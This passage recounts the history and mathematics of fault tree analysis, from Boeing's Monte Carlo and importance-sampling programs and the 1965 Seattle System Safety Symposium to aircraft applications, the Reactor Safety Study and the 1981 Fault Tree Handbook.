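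Even the recommended choice can give a crude estimate. With the same probabilities, (A + B)(A + C) reduces to A + BC, or 2 in 10,000. The quick remedy gives about 1 in 100, which is fifty times too high, whereas the uncorrected calculation would have been too low by only a factor of two. Overestimating is safer, but an error this large could lead designers to fix a branch that did not need it, so it makes sense to use the quick remedy as a first check and do the algebra if the result looks alarming.

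Both remedies depend on someone noticing that the fault is repeated. If Sylvania and Autonetics had drawn the same failed power supply under different names, only Boeing could have found the repetition, when it combined their trees.

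## Computer evaluation and the 1965 System Safety Symposium

Boolean algebra corrects the error from repeated faults, but the work grows quickly with the size of the tree. Suppose an AND gate joins ten OR gates, each with ten faults beneath it. The tree has only 11 gates, yet ten billion combinations of one fault from each OR gate would cause the top event. Real trees are less extreme. Boeing estimated in its aircraft booklet that a tree with 100 gates typically has thousands of such combinations and a tree with 200 gates has millions.

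Boeing's engineers needed only the likeliest routes to the top event and a rough estimate of its probability. They got both from Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs many random trials of the system and counts the outcomes.

### How a trial works

In the simplest version, which DeLong describes, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each basic event. If a part has a 5 percent chance of failing, a number below 0.05 counts as a failure. The program then works up through the gates to determine whether the top event occurs and, if it does, records which faults were responsible. If the top event occurs 100 times in a million trials, its estimated probability is 1 in 10,000. If one set of faults caused half of those 100 occurrences, the designers can start with that set.

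A more detailed version draws the time at which each part fails. For a part with a constant failure rate λ, the chance that it still works after t hours is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to a random number U and solving for t gives

t = −ln(U) / λ

For a part that fails once per million hours, a draw of 0.5 gives a failure after about 693,000 hours, and a draw of 0.99 gives one after about 10,000 hours. The part fails within ten years only if the draw is above about 0.916, which happens in about 8 percent of trials.

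*Fault Tree Analysis, Methods, and Applications* (Lee, Grosh and colleagues, 1985) describes how a program uses such failure times to find the dangerous combinations. The program marks parts as failed one at a time, earliest first, until the top event occurs. It then removes any failure that was not needed to cause the top event. The remaining failures form a minimal cut set, a combination of faults that causes the top event but would not if any one were missing.

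Failure times also let the program account for repair. If each fault lasts for its effective duration, τ, an AND gate has an output only while all of its inputs overlap. The program can also check the order of the faults, which was important for the water heater's relief valve.

The program draws one failure time for each event and uses it wherever the event appears, so repeated events need no special treatment. Analysts still have to give a repeated event the same name everywhere, or the program will treat it as several independent events.

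### Why rare events take so many trials

The accuracy of a simulation depends on how often the top event occurs in it. If the expected number of occurrences is k, the actual count typically differs from it by about √k, which is a relative error of 1/√k. An estimate accurate to about 10 percent therefore needs about 100 occurrences. For an event with probability p, that takes about 100/p trials, or 100 million trials if p is one in a million.

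Boeing's figures follow the same rule. The company said that estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 would require about ten million trials. A typical tree with 300 gates took a tenth of a second per trial, so the run would take about 275 hours of computer time. At that speed, a run for an event with a probability of one in a million would take nearly four months. Boeing also warned that one run would seldom be enough, since engineers had to repeat the calculation for each design they wanted to compare.

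The solution was importance sampling, in which the analyst makes failures artificially frequent and then corrects the count. If two independent faults under an AND gate each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, the top event has a probability of one in a million. For the simulation, the analyst raises both fault probabilities to 1 in 10, so the faults coincide in about 1 trial in 100. Each fault now occurs 100 times too often, so the program counts each coincidence as 1/10,000 of an occurrence. In 10,000 trials, about 100 coincidences add up to 0.01 of an occurrence, and dividing by the number of trials gives one in a million. The error is still about 10 percent, but the simulation needs 10,000 trials instead of 100 million.

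In a larger tree, the analyst has to choose carefully which probabilities to raise, and by how much. If the same tree also had a fault that could cause the top event by itself, with a probability of one in a million, the true total would be two in a million. If the analyst forgot to raise that fault's probability, 99 percent of runs of 10,000 trials would miss it and give half the true figure.

Raising every event's probability does not work either. DeLong mentions trees with about 200 basic events. If each had a real probability of 1 in 1,000 and the analyst raised them all to 1 in 10, a typical trial would contain 20 failures. When two particular faults coincide in reality, the chance that the other 198 parts are all working is more than 80 percent, but in the simulation it would be about one in a billion. The correction would give such a trial an enormous weight, but it would almost never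 occur, so the estimate would usually be far too low.

Boeing increased the frequency of failures while keeping the most likely routes the most frequent. It reported that 1,000 trials were then usually enough. Each trial took about ten times as long, but the 275-hour run fell to 17 minutes.

### Boeing's programs and an alternative

Boeing's early programs used plain trials. DeLong cites a March 1968 company report by R. J. Schroder on importance sampling, and Boeing still called the technique new that November. The Boeing engineers who spoke about computer methods in 1965 were therefore probably describing the slower, plain simulation.

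Ericson mentions two more Boeing programs, a "12-phase" simulation program and one that drew fault trees on a Calcomp plotter, which used a long roll of paper. He dates both only to the period 1961 to 1970. He does not explain the 12 phases, but they were probably the stages of a mission. Boeing's booklet divides a flight into ten stages, from starting the engines to shutting them down, because failure rates change from stage to stage. For instance, an engine is more likely to fail at full power than at idle.

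By 1970, according to DeLong, there was also a program for the IBM 7094, a large scientific computer, that evaluated fault trees without simulation. It used the failure rates and durations of repairable faults, the same inputs as Boeing's hand formulas. DeLong recommended this "Lambda-Tau" method for medium-sized systems, provided that failures were rare and repairs quick compared with the period of operation.

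The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built unmanned spacecraft for NASA, rejected simulation. In *Reliability Computation Using Fault Tree Analysis*, Chelson (1971) acknowledged that simulation handled repair well, but the laboratory's spacecraft would not be repaired in flight, and simulation often needed millions of trials. His program instead derived a formula for the top event. It redrew the tree as a block diagram, with the inputs of an OR gate in series and those of an AND gate in parallel, and used an existing program to calculate the probability that the system would work. The laboratory had also used a fault tree to investigate why the Surveyor 2 spacecraft had started tumbling, rather than to predict reliability.

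Other programmers automated the Boolean algebra. Lee and colleagues describe a program called ELRAFT that represented each basic event by a prime number, so it could store a combination of faults as a product. If A is 2, B is 3 and C is 5, the combination AB is 6 and ABC is 30. Since 6 divides 30, ABC contains AB and is redundant. A computer could thus use division to apply the rule X + XZ = X, which the Bell Labs engineers had applied by hand.

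### The Seattle symposium

Boeing and the University of Washington sponsored the System Safety Symposium in Seattle in June 1965. Ericson calls it the first system safety conference and says the first technical papers on fault trees appeared there. Earlier company reports on the method, including the Bell Labs study and Boeing's programme plan, were written for the Air Force and its contractors.

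DeLong gives the fullest list of the fault tree papers. Five came from Boeing and one from Bell Labs:

| Speaker | Organisation | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Haasl | Boeing | Advanced Concepts in Fault Tree Analysis |
| Mearns | Bell Labs | Fault Tree Analysis: The Study of Unlikely Events in Complex Systems |
| Feutz | Boeing | Application of Fault Tree Analysis to Dynamic Systems |
| Kanda | Boeing | Concept of System Safety Math |
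| Michels | Boeing | Computer Evaluation of Fault Tree Model |
| Nagel | Boeing | Monte Carlo Method to Compute Fault Tree Probabilities |

This list includes only the programme's fault tree papers. DeLong says the published proceedings contain all the talks, but he does not name the others. Recht confirms three of the titles, with slightly different wording, and adds T. A. Waldeck as a co-author of Feutz's paper.

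Later writers cite these papers far more often than they describe them. Lee and colleagues credit David Haasl with rules for deciding which type of gate to use and what to put beneath it. His symposium paper is a likely source, but its title alone cannot confirm this. The *Fault Tree Handbook*, which Haasl later helped to write, sorts component faults into primary, secondary and command faults, and Ericson explains the difference. In a primary fault, the part fails from an internal cause, as when a light bulb burns out. In a secondary fault, the part fails from an external cause. Ericson's example is a fuel tank shot with an armour-piercing arrow. In a command fault, the part works properly but at the wrong time, as when a drawbridge opens because someone pressed the button by accident.

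Any one of the three is enough, so they belong under an OR gate. The analyst then asks what produced the false command and repeats the process one step further back. This is useful because an engineer who thinks only of broken parts could easily leave out a working part that responds to a false command, which was the original worry about Minuteman. It is unclear how much of this scheme Haasl had worked out by 1965.

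The paper by A. B. Mearns, whom Ericson names as Watson's partner in the invention, is even harder to assess. DeLong says only that it described fault trees. Its title suggests a general account of the method and its purpose. An account of the method's origins by someone from Bell Labs would be valuable evidence, but the later citations do not show whether Mearns gave one.

This report relies only on the titles of the papers by Kanda, Michels and Nagel, which all concern calculation. Nagel's title shows that Boeing was working on Monte Carlo evaluation by June 1965. Feutz's paper was probably about aircraft or similar systems, because Boeing's booklet used "dynamic systems" in that sense.

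Writing twenty years later, Lee and colleagues dated widespread interest in fault trees from the symposium. DeLong's survey of the literature supports them. He found in 1970 that the six papers and the Bell Labs study were the main references in articles published after 1965. Minuteman contracts had also spread the method. DeLong lists another paper from June 1965 by J. B. Peller of Autonetics, one of the seven companies in Boeing's programme. The symposium probably helped by giving people outside that programme something to read and cite. By April 1966, Recht had published an introduction in *National Safety News*, a magazine for safety specialists in general.

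### Fault trees for aircraft

Boeing issued *Fault Tree for Safety* for aircraft designers in January 1966, seven months after the symposium, and replaced it with an updated edition in November 1968. DeLong names A. F. Hixenbaugh as the author of the later edition. By then Boeing had used fault trees on its planned supersonic airliner and other commercial aircraft, which is consistent with Ericson's date of about 1966 for the company's first such work.

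Fault trees for aircraft needed more kinds of gate. In an aircraft that switches automatically to emergency power, a failure of the switch matters only if it comes before the main supply fails. Boeing represented this with a PRIORITY AND gate, which requires the faults to occur in a set order. Another gate covered cases in which any N of M faults are enough to cause an event. If any three of ten failures would cause it, one such gate replaces 120 combinations. Other gates added up small leaks to determine whether the total exceeded the air supply to a pressurised cabin. Chelson, however, left the PRIORITY AND gate out of his program because experience had shown it to be of little value.

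Boeing demonstrated the whole procedure on an imaginary large aircraft that loses directional control during take-off because its landing gear steering fails. The computer ran 1,000 trials of 100,000 flight hours each, with importance sampling. The top event occurred 134 times, or about 12 times in 100 million flight hours after correcting for the importance sampling.

The printout also showed which faults were responsible. One was the linkage of the pilot's rudder pedals, which came apart once in 7,700 hours on average and contributed 2 of the 12 occurrences. Boeing reran the simulation assuming a linkage that would last ten times as long, along with four other changes. The linkage's contribution fell to 0.2 and the total to about 4.

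The comparison is more convincing for the large contributors than for the small ones. Many of the smaller faults appeared only four times in the sample, and a count of four can easily be wrong by half. Their ranking was therefore little more than a guess, though the designers did not need it before dealing with the linkage.

The US Army was also adopting the method. DeLong wrote his manual because the Army expected to require fault trees in its contracts for complex systems of any type, and its engineers would have to check the results. By 1970 the National Safety Council, the Army's Picatinny Arsenal and the University of Washington were teaching courses that covered fault trees.

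### Nuclear power and the Handbook

Like the Minuteman analysts, nuclear engineers could not wait for enough accidents to measure the risk. Reactors also had many safety systems that crews could test and repair. In 1970 W. E. Vesely developed a way to calculate, without simulation, how the probability of a top event changes over time when parts are repairable. Lee and colleagues call it a most important advance.

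The largest early application was the Reactor Safety Study, a US government assessment of accident risks at nuclear power plants in the 1970s. Lee and colleagues count 1,300 pages on fault trees in it. The study also used Monte Carlo simulation in a new way, to account for uncertainty in the failure rates themselves. A program drew many possible values for the rates and recalculated the result each time, which gave a range instead of a single probability. The range partly answers the Bell Labs engineers' complaint that people trust a definite number too readily, but it does not account for faults that the analysts left off the tree.

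Haasl's teaching connects this work with Boeing's. His course introduced Lambert to fault trees, as Lambert acknowledges in *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis* (1975), and Lambert later worked as a fault tree analyst on the Reactor Safety Study. Haasl had left Boeing by then for a firm called the Institute of System Sciences. From 1975 he taught a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with Norman Roberts of the University of Washington and members of the commission's staff. More than 200 of the commission's employees and contractors had taken it by January 1981.

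The *Fault Tree Handbook* grew out of that course. Vesely and colleagues, including Haasl and Roberts, published it in 1981 as the course's textbook and as a record of material that nobody had written down elsewhere. A group reviewing the commission's risk assessments had recommended wider use of fault trees, and Vesely's team hoped the book would make the practice more systematic. It helped standardise a method that engineers had until then learned largely from company reports, conference papers and one another.

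Engineers now use fault trees in most industries, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fault tree. Boolean context, analysis and mathematical bases*. Researchers still study rare events and repeated events; Dang and colleagues wrote about the latter in 2025. *Adaptive Importance Sampling Based on Fault Tree Analysis* (2024) applies a modern form of weighted sampling to a system from the nuclear industry.
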